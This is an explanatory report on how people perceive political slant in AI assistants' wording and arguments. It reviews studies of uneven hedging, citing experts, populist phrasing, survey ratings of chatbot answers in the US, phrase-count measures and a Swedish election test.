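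A better test would state each policy in both directions. A model could argue for and against limits on carbon emissions, and for and against repealing those limits. If it hedged more whenever it opposed something, the cause would be a general preference for supporting proposals over opposing them. If it hedged more when opposing the limits and when supporting their repeal, the extra hedges would be linked to the conservative position.

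### Evidence with a political direction

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They classified the arguments on most topics as libertarian or authoritarian, left or right, or both. They also measured whether an answer asserted an argument or raised it only to dismiss it.

This measure compares two ways of counting the words an answer gives to each side. Suppose an answer gives each side 60 words, but 20 of one side's words describe an argument that the answer then rejects. If every word counts, the split is 50–50. If only the words the answer uses to assert something count, the split is 60 words to 40, so the favoured side's share rises by 10 percentage points.

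Every model gave more emphasis to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, and the pattern of assertion and dismissal mostly favored the same positions. Two human annotators closely agreed with the AI grader on a sample of its decisions about which arguments an answer asserted or dismissed. This pattern is better evidence of a political lean than the hedging gap, but dismissing an argument is a matter of content more than tone. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan left hedge words such as "might" out of their word counts, so their results do not show how often models used them on each side.

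*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a voice assistant that hedged more when arguing one side of a political question than the other. Researchers told it to argue either that feminism had gone "too far" or that it had "not gone far enough". It made a coherent, evidence-based case for "not far enough", even to users who disagreed. When told to argue "too far", it hedged and changed the subject, and users' opinions shifted less. The researchers suspect that the instruction conflicted with a lean the model already had. Users also resisted the "too far" argument more, which may have made the assistant more cautious.

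### The cost of hedging everything

Making a model hedge every political claim equally would remove uneven hedging, but Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* why this would not be enough. They gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They scored whether the two answers used similar rhetoric, including similar caveats, and separately scored whether the answers were helpful. A model that hedges everything can do well on the first score while telling users very little.

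When the team trained a model for balanced rhetoric alone, it tended towards this uniform caution, so they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. A perfectly balanced but noncommittal answer then received little reward. They also rewarded direct help on a separate set of prompts. After this training, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on balanced rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%.

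These scores are based on the assumption that both subjects in a pair deserve similar treatment. That is reasonable for a request to praise or criticise two presidents, but less reasonable for factual claims with unequal evidence. If researchers were 90% sure that rent control helps existing tenants and 60% sure that it reduces supply, saying "may" about both would be balanced but would hide the difference in certainty.

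An assistant can make uneven hedges easier to judge by explaining them. Berger recommends saying what the uncertainty is about, because this makes the speaker seem more confident and builds trust. Instead of "it may reduce supply", an assistant could say that supply fell in some cities but not others, depending on whether landlords could convert their flats for sale. A sceptical reader could then check whether the evidence justified the doubt.

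## Deference to experts and language against elites

Phrases such as "experts agree that" could make a speaker sound like a Democrat if Americans associate experts with Democrats and assume the same of anyone who cites them. There is good evidence that Americans think of many experts as liberal, but very little that they infer the politics of people who cite experts. Researchers have also tested the opposite style, in which a speaker praises ordinary people and attacks elites, and some versions of it sound conservative.

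### Trust in scientists by party

In October 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,111 American adults how much confidence they had in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence. Republican confidence fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and has been fairly steady since. Democratic confidence has stayed close to 90%.

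*Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifty years ago, unlike today, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did. Which party has more trust in official information can change much faster. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Donald Trump returned to the White House between those two dates. An assistant that cited federal agencies throughout those two years would have pleased different users at the end than at the beginning.

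These surveys asked people how they regard scientists and agencies, not what they infer about someone who cites them. The gap in trust would also be a weak basis for guessing a speaker's party. If everyone with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists cited them and nobody else did, the likelihood ratio would be 90/65, or about 1.4. A listener who started from even odds should then put the chance that the speaker is a Democrat at only 58%.

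A speaker who professed "a great deal" of confidence in scientists would reveal more about their party, because 44% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans say they have that much. That ratio of about 3.4 implies a 77% chance that the speaker is a Democrat. But an assistant can cite a study without professing that confidence.

People can also distrust scientists for reasons that have little to do with party. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults in which trust depended less on judgements of expertise than on whether people felt scientists were on the side of people like them. Although 63% of respondents had high trust in scientists overall, only 42% had high trust in government scientists and 34% in scientists at private companies.

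### The politics people attribute to experts

For *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists* (2024), Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte asked 1,000 Americans to rate scientists from 20 disciplines on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. On average, participants rated every discipline as liberal or moderate. Conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did, especially when they thought the scientists were liberal.

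In another of their experiments, 199 Americans read about scientists at a research institute with either a liberal or a conservative reputation. The more conservative participants were, the less they trusted scientists at the liberal institute and the more they trusted those at the conservative one. This suggests that many conservatives who distrust scientists are reacting to the scientists' perceived politics rather than to science itself.

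Hubner, Lerner and Shulman (2026) found in *How the public evaluates various sources of scientific information* that people perceived public health experts and academic scientists as more liberal, but did not associate medical doctors or industry scientists with either side. When giving the same advice, an assistant that writes "doctors recommend" may therefore sound less political than one that writes "public health experts recommend".

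*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) contains the closest test of whether expertise itself suggests a political view. In its third study, 1,776 participants read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience of the subject, or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Some participants learned whether the researcher was pro-life or pro-choice, and the rest had to guess.

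If people associated expertise with liberal politics, they should have guessed "pro-choice" more often for the better-qualified researcher. The researcher's qualifications had no detectable effect on their guesses. This is evidence against a general perceived link between expertise and liberalism, but Hubner and colleagues' findings suggest that a doctor may be the kind of expert least likely to reveal one. The result also may not apply to an assistant that quotes experts, because participants judged an expert.

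Once participants knew the researcher's view, that view affected their trust more than twice as much as qualifications did. They trusted a poorly qualified researcher who agreed with them (5.05 on average) more than a well-qualified one who disagreed (4.01). Pro-life and pro-choice participants did not differ detectably in this bias.

People can also infer an expert's politics from the subject the expert discusses. In a 2015 experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, the risks a scientist discussed sometimes changed people's impressions of the scientist's politics. Liberals revised their impressions more when the subject was the risks of marijuana than when it was another issue.

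*Due deference to denialism*, a philosophical paper, gives a reason to expect that citing a consensus could have a similar effect. People decide whom to believe partly by looking for signs of incompetence or ill will. The paper argues that once a scientific question becomes political, people on one side may see stating the consensus as a sign of ill will. If so, "experts agree" could signal a party affiliation in an answer about climate change but not in one about treating a sprained ankle.

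### The same claim from different sources

A party label tends to raise trust among the party's supporters and lower it among its opponents. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* demonstrates this with messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Republicans' trust averaged 4.07 out of 10 for a messenger from their own party and 3.04 for one from the other party. For Democrats, the figures were 5.77 and 4.51. The messenger's party also affected support for the technology, but only by about 0.4 points in each group.

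Expert labels do not seem to divide people in this way. Dolan (2025), in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*, describes an experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova of Sciences Po in Paris, in which 1,054 American adults rated the accuracy of four claims. The researcher credited the claims to an expert in a particular field, to a "scientist" or to nobody. Overall, participants rated claims as more accurate when they were credited to an expert, and the effect was clearest for two of the four.

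| Claim | Effect of naming a specific expert on liberals | Effect of naming a specific expert on conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing rich people and corporations reduces government income | Claim seemed more accurate | Claim seemed more accurate |
| Human activity causes climate change | No difference | Claim seemed more accurate |

In one experiment, the label "environmental scientist" made conservatives less doubtful about climate change, even though they trusted every type of expert less than liberals did. This suggests that they did not hear the label as "Democrat". But the sample was not nationally representative, and participants judged the claims without guessing anyone's politics.

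An institution's name can carry more political information than the word "scientist". *How political leanings can skew perceptions of academic findings* (Dolan, 2023) reports two experiments by Lauren Ratliff Santoro and Emily Sydnor. In one, 835 people read about climate change research attributed to the University of California at Berkeley, which many Americans consider liberal, to Texas A&M, which they consider more conservative, or to no named university. Liberals found research that contradicted their views less credible when it was attributed to Texas A&M. The attribution made little difference to conservatives.

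A second experiment, on the causes of racial wealth gaps, had a similar result with an invented university. Sydnor warned that the samples contained more liberals than conservatives, so the experiments may have missed an effect among conservatives. Still, a developer who worries only about how conservatives react to elite universities could overlook liberals who discount research from places they consider conservative.

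The make-up of a group can affect how convincing its agreement is. In *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, participants read about ten legislators who had voted on an optional provision of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. When participants knew that half the legislators were Republicans and half were Democrats, they viewed the provision more favourably if nine had voted for it (5.12) than if six had (4.41). Without that information, the size of the majority made no significant difference. Legislators are politicians, so the result may not apply to scientists. But "experts agree" might persuade more people if they knew the experts came from both political sides.

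### People who distrust experts in general

Party affiliation does not fully explain why some people reject experts. *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (Merkley, 2020) studied anti-intellectualism, a general mistrust of intellectuals and experts. In an article for Good Authority, Merkley notes that this mistrust often accompanies conservatism, religious fundamentalism and populism but is distinct from them. It also predicted opposition to the scientific consensus on nuclear power, genetically modified food, water fluoridation and climate change more consistently than party or ideology did.

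Merkley told some of 3,614 participants what experts believed about these four subjects. This raised support for the experts' positions by an average of six points among people with little anti-intellectual feeling, but lowered it by nine points among strong anti-intellectuals. Merkley estimated that 20% to 25% of Americans distrust experts.

Some participants had also read a news report with populist rhetoric, based on coverage of a Trump rally. Some versions credited a key quotation to Trump for Republican readers and to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders for Democrats and independents. Among people who read the populist rhetoric, anti-intellectualism predicted twice as strongly whether the expert consensus would convince them.

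Two Republicans could therefore react to "experts agree" in opposite ways, and a Democrat who distrusts experts could react like a Republican who distrusts them. The experiment also shows how an assistant's citations could backfire without sounding partisan, since a user may resent being told what experts think regardless of the experts' party.

### Speaking for the people and against elites

Political scientists often define populism as the belief that a good, unified people is in conflict with a corrupt elite. They call this a "thin" ideology because it implies no particular policies. Politicians combine it with a "host" ideology, such as hostility to immigration on the right or socialism on the left. *Can (Thin) Populism be Manipulated without Manipulating Host Ideology?* (Neuner, 2025) tested whether listeners guess the host ideology from populist rhetoric alone.

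Neuner used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of profiles whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. In May 2024, 1,403 Americans each compared six pairs of invented politicians, and 690 Britons did the same in March 2025. Each politician made a vague promise, such as to "prioritize our children as they are the future". Some also promised to defend the will of "the people" or of a more specific group, or contrasted themselves with an elite. Participants chose which politician in each pair was more conservative and which was more likely to support reducing immigration.

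| Phrase | Effect on Americans' guesses when no party was shown | Effect on Britons' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| "The people" | No more right-wing than with no such phrase | No more right-wing than with no such phrase |
| "The American people" or "the British people" | More conservative and more opposed to immigration | Same direction, but stronger |
| "Honest, hardworking citizens" | More conservative and more opposed to immigration | Did not follow the American pattern |
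| "The corrupt elite" | No clear difference from "Washington insiders" or "out-of-touch bureaucrats" | More opposed to immigration |

For Americans, the political clue was the mention of a nation or a type of citizen. Dolan (2025), in *Populist appeals often signal ideology, even when no policies are mentioned*, reports that attacking a "corrupt elite" did not consistently affect Americans' guesses about a politician's policies, though it strongly affected whether they thought the politician was likely to call the political class crooked. In Britain, the same phrase did suggest a position on immigration. People in the two countries may imagine different elites, or different politicians complaining about them.

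The American effects also appeared only when participants had to choose between two politicians, not when they rated each one separately. In three of the four relevant comparisons, participants picked politicians who used the more specific phrases at a rate not clearly different from 50%. Those politicians seemed more right-wing mainly when compared with politicians who said "the people" or used no such phrase.

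About half the American participants also saw whether each politician was a Democrat or a Republican. Among them, "the American people" had a weaker effect on how conservative a politician seemed, though it still made a difference compared with "the people". Only one of the four overall tests of whether showing the party changed the phrases' effects was statistically significant. The evidence that a party label overrides these phrases is therefore weaker than the evidence that a stated policy overrides a background photograph.

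Even the vague promises affected guesses about ideology, which Neuner had not expected. Developers cannot assume that a bland phrase has no political meaning.

A much larger British experiment tested whether populist rhetoric helps a politician. In March 2022 the polling company YouGov surveyed 8,890 people, who rated an invented candidate before and after reading the candidate's argument on one of nine issues. Some arguments praised the British people and criticised elites, while others took the same position without populist language. On average, populist language lowered support for the candidate slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. The penalty was clear among people with weak populist attitudes but not among those with strong ones.

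Overall, populist arguments changed opinions on the issues no more than other arguments did. They were more persuasive among people who already liked the candidate and less persuasive among those who did not. A populist assistant might therefore please users who already trusted it but put off some of the others.

The researchers chose Britain partly because both main parties had used populist rhetoric, so voters were less likely to link it to one party. But the study's populist arguments referred to "the British people", a phrase that made politicians seem more conservative in Neuner's experiment. Some participants may therefore have disliked the politics they inferred rather than the populist style.

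### Why the opposite style need not sound liberal

Even if populist speech sounds conservative, speech that cites experts does not necessarily sound liberal. Suppose, for example, that there are equal numbers of Democratic and Republican speakers and that each speaker uses one of three styles.

| Style | Share of Democrats who use it | Share of Republicans who use it | Chance that a speaker who uses it is a Democrat |
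|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks elites | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Cites experts | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Does neither | 75% | 70% | 52% |

In this example, attacking elites is a fairly good sign that a speaker is a Republican, but citing experts is not a sign of either party. Speakers who do not attack elites must be more likely than average to be Democrats, but only very slightly, because they are such a large group. Citing experts would suggest that a speaker is a Democrat only if Democrats did it more often, or if listeners believed they did.

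Neuner's experiment cannot show what listeners believe about this, because it compared populist phrases with silence, not with praise for experts. The elites that populists attack are often politicians or rich people, whom experts may also criticise. A speaker who cites economists to argue that billionaires have bought Congress both defers to experts and attacks an elite.

An experiment could test whether deferring to experts or attacking them makes a speaker sound partisan. Researchers would give people the same claim with no source, with "experts agree that", or with an attack on experts, and ask them to guess the speaker's party. The experiment should include topics with no obvious political side, such as sleep or cooking, and report Democrats' and Republicans' guesses separately. To apply the result to AI, researchers would need to tell some participants that the speaker was an AI assistant.

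### Naming an institution or giving its evidence

An assistant can rely on an institution's authority or explain what the institution found. The table shows an invented sentence about a city's new speed limit written both ways.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Names the institution | "Experts at the state transport department say that the new speed limit has made Main Street safer." |
| Gives the evidence | "Main Street had 40 crashes in the year before the new speed limit and 25 in the year after." |

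A reader who distrusts the state government has an easy reason to reject the first sentence. The second gives that reader something to check and contains no name that could suggest a party. But it makes a weaker claim, since crashes might have fallen for another reason, such as roadworks that kept drivers away. If the department has ruled that out, leaving out its conclusion deprives the reader of useful information.

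Some evidence suggests that explaining the reasons for a claim helps persuade people who distrust experts. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise* reports that stronger arguments affected populists and non-populists to a similar degree. Populists were still more likely to consider expert advice poorly reasoned and politically biased, and these judgements accounted for nearly all of their greater reluctance to accept it. Good evidence might therefore make an answer more convincing to populists without removing their suspicion of bias.

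Presenting evidence instead of citing experts is not always practical. Few users can assess the statistics behind a drug trial, and Güngör and colleagues point out that people have to depend on others for most of what they know. The choice of evidence can also favour one side, even if the answer never mentions an expert.

An assistant can often give both the evidence and its source: "Crashes on Main Street fell from 40 to 25 in the year after the new speed limit, while similar streets nearby saw no change, according to the state transport department." Readers who distrust the department may still doubt the numbers, but they will know which records to check.

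## How Americans rate the slant of AI answers

Large surveys have asked Americans how slanted they find real AI answers, or whether they approve of them. Readers see wording and content together, so these surveys cannot isolate the effect of the assistant voice. They can still test whether answers seem further to the left when they are made more measured, as they should if Americans hear measured, two-sided prose as left-wing.

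### How readers scored the answers

The main study of perceived slant is by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 AI models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). A sample of 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 assessments of the answers, an average of 18 per person and about 250 for each combination of model and question.

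Respondents compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. This kept the companies' reputations from influencing the ratings.

The researchers also asked about each answer separately, because comparing two answers shows only which one leans further, not whether either is neutral. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* explains that respondents said whether they found an answer slanted and, if so, in which direction. The researchers then averaged these judgements for each model.

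For example, a survey might count "slanted towards Democrats" as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "slanted towards Republicans" as +1. If 50% of readers choose the first, 30% the second and 20% the third, the answer scores −0.3. An answer would score 0 if nobody found it slanted, but also if 40% of readers found it slanted towards Democrats and another 40% towards Republicans. An average near zero is therefore good evidence of neutrality only if the separate results for Democrats and Republicans are near zero too.

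*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) quotes instructions from the study that told the models to write for ninth-graders (pupils of about 14), avoid the first person and leave out a title, so the models were not writing in their usual voice. They produced short essays, which seldom need remarks such as "That's a fair question". The ratings are therefore more informative about hedging and even tone than about courtesy. Because every model had the same style instructions, differences in ratings between companies probably came mostly from the arguments in their models' essays.

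### What Democrats and Republicans perceived

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. They thought one widely used model leaned left on 24 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in models from seven.

Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. The models from Elon Musk's company xAI came second. Across all respondents, the average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were not statistically distinguishable from neutral.

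Google's score counts against the idea that the assistant voice itself sounds left-wing. Google's models followed the same style instructions as the others, so if impersonal, even-toned prose were enough to make an answer sound liberal, Google's answers should have sounded liberal too.

The answers on the death penalty suggest that readers were reacting instead to the arguments an answer made. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. It mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility that executions deter crime. Readers placed this calmly worded but one-sided answer on the left. Hall's essay describes an answer to the same question from Amazon's model Nova that readers considered fairly right-slanted, so they can evidently recognize a conservative argument when an AI writes it.

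The team repeated the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025. Respondents again rated every model as noticeably left-leaning except Google's Gemini, which scored near neutral. This time they placed xAI's Grok furthest left, even though Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Republicans perceived the most slant, but Democrats also thought that three of the five models shown leaned left.

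Grok has a reputation for bluntness, but the study's instructions may have removed much of its usual manner, so its score doesn't show that a model can sound left-wing without sounding polite. All of these scores are also for models from 2025 that their developers have since replaced.

### What happened when models tried to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had respondents rate the results. The answers became more ambivalent and more likely to include words and phrases such as "balance", "careful", "complex", "sides" and "careful consideration". When a Google model was asked about the death penalty, the answer expressed uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus".

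Respondents perceived less slant in these answers, thought they were higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the models that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived left-wing slant most among Republicans, whose interest in using the models rose modestly.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that Americans hear measured prose as left-wing. Readers rated the more careful answers as less left-wing, even though Tjón's description of AI as speaking like a technocrat fits "careful consideration" at least as well as it fits a plain argument for abolition. The change was greatest among the people who were expected to find measured language partisan.

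However, the instruction changed the content as well as the tone, because a model that might have argued for one side now presented both. Suppose the added arguments moved an answer's rating 10 points to the right and the careful tone moved it 3 points to the left. The observed shift would be 7 points to the right, the same as if the arguments had moved it 7 points and the tone had done nothing. The result therefore rules out a leftward effect of tone large enough to outweigh the change in content, but not a smaller one.

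In the late-summer survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers rated as unslanted than to answers slanted towards either party. By contrast, Walker and colleagues found that listeners trusted human speakers most when the speakers used the language of the listeners' own side. Perhaps people expect impartiality from a machine but not from a stranger with an opinion. Readers may also be slower to call an answer slanted when they like it, in which case quality would affect perceived slant as well as the reverse. This second explanation applies less to the test of neutral instructions, because the researchers chose which answers would be neutral.

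### Facts, values and a facts-only tone

The three researchers doubt that readers called answers left-leaning simply because the answers contained accurate information that the readers' own side dislikes. Most of the questions in the study involve conflicts between values that facts cannot resolve. For instance, evidence about deterrence cannot settle how to weigh retribution against mercy. The researchers also point out that Democrats, Republicans and independents all perceived slant on many topics, which would be surprising if the ratings only reflected Republican annoyance at inconvenient facts.

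Agreement between Democrats and Republicans is weaker evidence that style has no effect, because the two parties can share a stereotype, as they did about Southern accents. If both also associated measured prose with Democrats, they would agree that AI answers leaned left, whatever the answers argued. But the neutral answers and Google's models count against that explanation, because they sounded measured without sounding especially left-wing.

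Hall thinks tone might matter more when the facts are clear, and the team planned to study questions of that kind next. Hall told Harrison that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might itself seem biased. Unlike the neutral answers, an answer in that tone expresses no doubt and offers no second side. If Hall is right, some conservatives might object to an assistant's confidence about climate change more than to its caution.

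### Approval of default and balanced answers

A newer survey used answers closer to what users normally see. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected 200 prompts from Reddit posts about 20 divisive issues. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to angry ones, and five models answered each with minimal instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote three more versions, one for each side of the issue and one that gave each side a short paragraph before saying that reasonable people disagree.

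The 7,434 American participants each read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it or how the researchers had prompted it. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". In the table, 0 means strong disagreement with that statement and 1 means strong agreement. The table groups participants by whether they took the more conservative or more liberal position on each issue, so the same person could be on the conservative side for one issue and the liberal side for another.

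| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The default answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. GPT's prose style was probably not the main reason. GPT also wrote liberal and conservative versions of its answers, and conservatives liked the conservative ones about as much as liberals liked the liberal ones (0.74 and 0.75). Each group also disliked the other side's answers to about the same degree. If conservatives objected to GPT's writing in general, they should have rated even its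 conservative answers lower.

The balanced version nearly eliminated the gap. Compared with GPT's default answers, it raised approval among conservatives by 0.08 and lowered it among liberals by 0.03. Conservatives therefore preferred the balanced answers, which used the two-sided manner that critics associate with AI.

These ratings measure how readers received the text, not what they inferred about politics. GPT may also have been less cautious than usual when told to argue for one side. If so, the symmetrical ratings are weaker evidence about its default voice.

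Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Those who liked the balanced answers were more likely than those who liked the defaults to praise a respectful, neutral tone, but less likely to mention clarity and concision. One person liked that Grok answered a question about gun control without trying to "sugar-coat it". Another rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the issue does not have two sides.

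The preference for balance did not hold for every group on every issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that argued their side. On police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all.

### Experiments that come close to isolating tone

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only a chatbot's tone, politeness or formality while keeping its arguments the same, then asked Democrats and Republicans about its politics or how much they trust it. The closest experiments changed something else about the chatbot, or changed the tone of a text that readers did not believe came from a chatbot.

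In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation still corrected their beliefs, but by 28% less than it did after a neutral message. The warning also reduced their trust in AI and their willingness to use it.

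A belief about a chatbot's politics can therefore do harm however the chatbot speaks. This is partly why the charge that AI sounds liberal matters even if it is wrong, since a user who has read it may trust the same polite answer less. But about 72% of the persuasive effect remained after a direct accusation of bias, and a faint political association with courtesy would presumably weaken it less than the accusation did.

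Another experiment, reported in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, varied respect separately from evidence. People in two countries wrote down their position on a political issue, and an AI model wrote a counterargument tailored to it. The researchers used separate prompts for the respectful tone and for the evidence, so that a more respectful reply would not also contain different evidence. But they told participants to imagine that the reply came from another social media user, so participants were judging a person's manners rather than a chatbot's.

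An experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether an AI model could make distrusted opinion headlines more acceptable with minimal changes in wording. Conservatives rated ten MSNBC headlines that other conservatives had picked as the least trustworthy of twenty. Across the whole project, AI editing made readers more receptive to news from the other side, though less than the models predicted. But the edits changed partisan wording, not courtesy or formality.

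In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants checked political headlines with two chatbots of opposite political leanings and then described how they perceived each one. Because the chatbots were designed to differ politically, these descriptions cannot show what leaning, if any, people would infer from tone alone.

### Counting partisan phrases

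In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) measured the politics of AI text by comparing it with congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022, rather than asking readers. Rozado selected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "illegal immigrants" and "government spending".

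Rozado then asked models for policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and calculated:

**slant = JSD(AI text, Democratic speeches) − JSD(AI text, Republican speeches)**

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of frequencies differ, and is zero when they are identical. If a model's use of the phrases had a divergence of 0.30 from the Democrats' and 0.35 from the Republicans', its slant would be −0.05. A negative number means the text is closer to Democratic speech.

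All 20 conversational models that Rozado tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The models date from about 2024 and include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5. The method also produced sensible results for news. Its scores for a million articles from 48 outlets had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' political bias.

The phrases reflect a model's choice of subjects and terms more than its voice. An even-handed answer about the minimum wage has to use the phrase "minimum wage", and each use counts as Democratic. "That's a fair question" would affect the score only if members of one party said "fair question" much more often than members of the other. A calm text and a furious one could receive almost the same score if they used the same partisan phrases.

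Rozado also suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. "Health insurance", for example, comes up more often than "fiscal year" in conversations that have nothing to do with Congress. If so, a model that writes like an ordinary person would score as slightly Democratic. Readers might not notice, since participants in Sloman and colleagues' experiments could barely tell which party favoured a near-synonym.

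Rozado also compared assistants with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants. The base models' vocabulary also leaned Democratic, but much less. The training that makes a model courteous and helpful may therefore also make its vocabulary more Democratic. But base models often produce incoherent text, which could hide a lean that was already there, and the comparison cannot show that courtesy itself contributes to the change.

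### A test in Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each combination came in neutral, positive and negative forms, which produced 148,302 responses in Swedish. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response supported the proposal, opposed it, balanced the two sides or refused the task. The researchers had not finished checking its judgements against human readers' judgements.

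When the prompt was neutral, the model behind ChatGPT gave mostly balanced or ambivalent responses on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only 9 and gave mostly one-sided support on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The two-sided manner that critics attribute to AI in general is therefore much more typical of some models than of others.

Five of the six models seem to have gone along with whatever the prompt proposed, so their support for a proposal was often not a sign of ideology. On a scale from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support), these five averaged 0.83 for introducing a third legal gender, which is usually associated with the left, and 0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which is usually associated with the right. Grok, the sixth model, opposed the first proposal (−0.46) and strongly supported the second (1.92). It was also more conservative than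 the other models on several questions about migration and crime.

All six models' responses were numerically closest to the positions of the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The scoring may also have tilted the result towards the Social Democrats. It gave every party a position of 1 or 2 points for or against each proposal, never 0, so a perfectly balanced model would be closest to whichever party had the fewest strong opinions.

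In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researcher Moa Johansson thinks most developers seem to want "fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". The study's labels can show whether a text balances two sides, but not whether Swedes find it inoffensive or associate its manner with a party. Sweden has eight parties in parliament, so there may be no single political side for Swedes to associate it with. The team also tested each prompt in isolation, but a chatbot's answers may change as it accumulates information about its user.

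### Why the rankings disagree

The same companies do well on some measures and badly on others.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's ranking of 20 models from about 2024, from least to most biased | GPT-4o 17th | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash 19th and 20th | 2nd |
| American readers, study published in May 2025 | Most left-leaning | Least slanted | Second most left-leaning (all xAI models) |
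| American readers, late summer 2025 | Left-leaning | Near neutral | Most left-leaning |
| Washington Post test, June 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Both sides in 93% of answers | More often left-leaning, but with more right-leaning answers than any other model |
| Swedish texts, summer 2026 | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals | Mostly balanced on 43 | Mostly balanced on 9, and more conservative on several issues |

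Some of the differences are due to new versions of the models, and others to what each measure counts. Rozado's ranking combines partisan phrases with three other tests, including an AI model's judgements of policy recommendations. Hall writes that AI models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of American readers. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, likewise found that people's perceptions of bias in the news differ from automatic evaluations. Software scores are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they perceive a slant.

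Schaul's test for The Washington Post used most of the questions and style instructions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the OpenAI model tested as GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

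Length may partly explain why OpenAI's model looked one-sided in that test and balanced in Sweden, where responses could run to several hundred words. A 30-word answer may have to drop either the second argument or the qualifications. But Gemini included both sides within the same limit, so a short answer need not be one-sided. Users who ask for short answers may still see more of a model's political lean and less of its measured manner than users who let it write at length.

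## The voices that developers and governments have asked for

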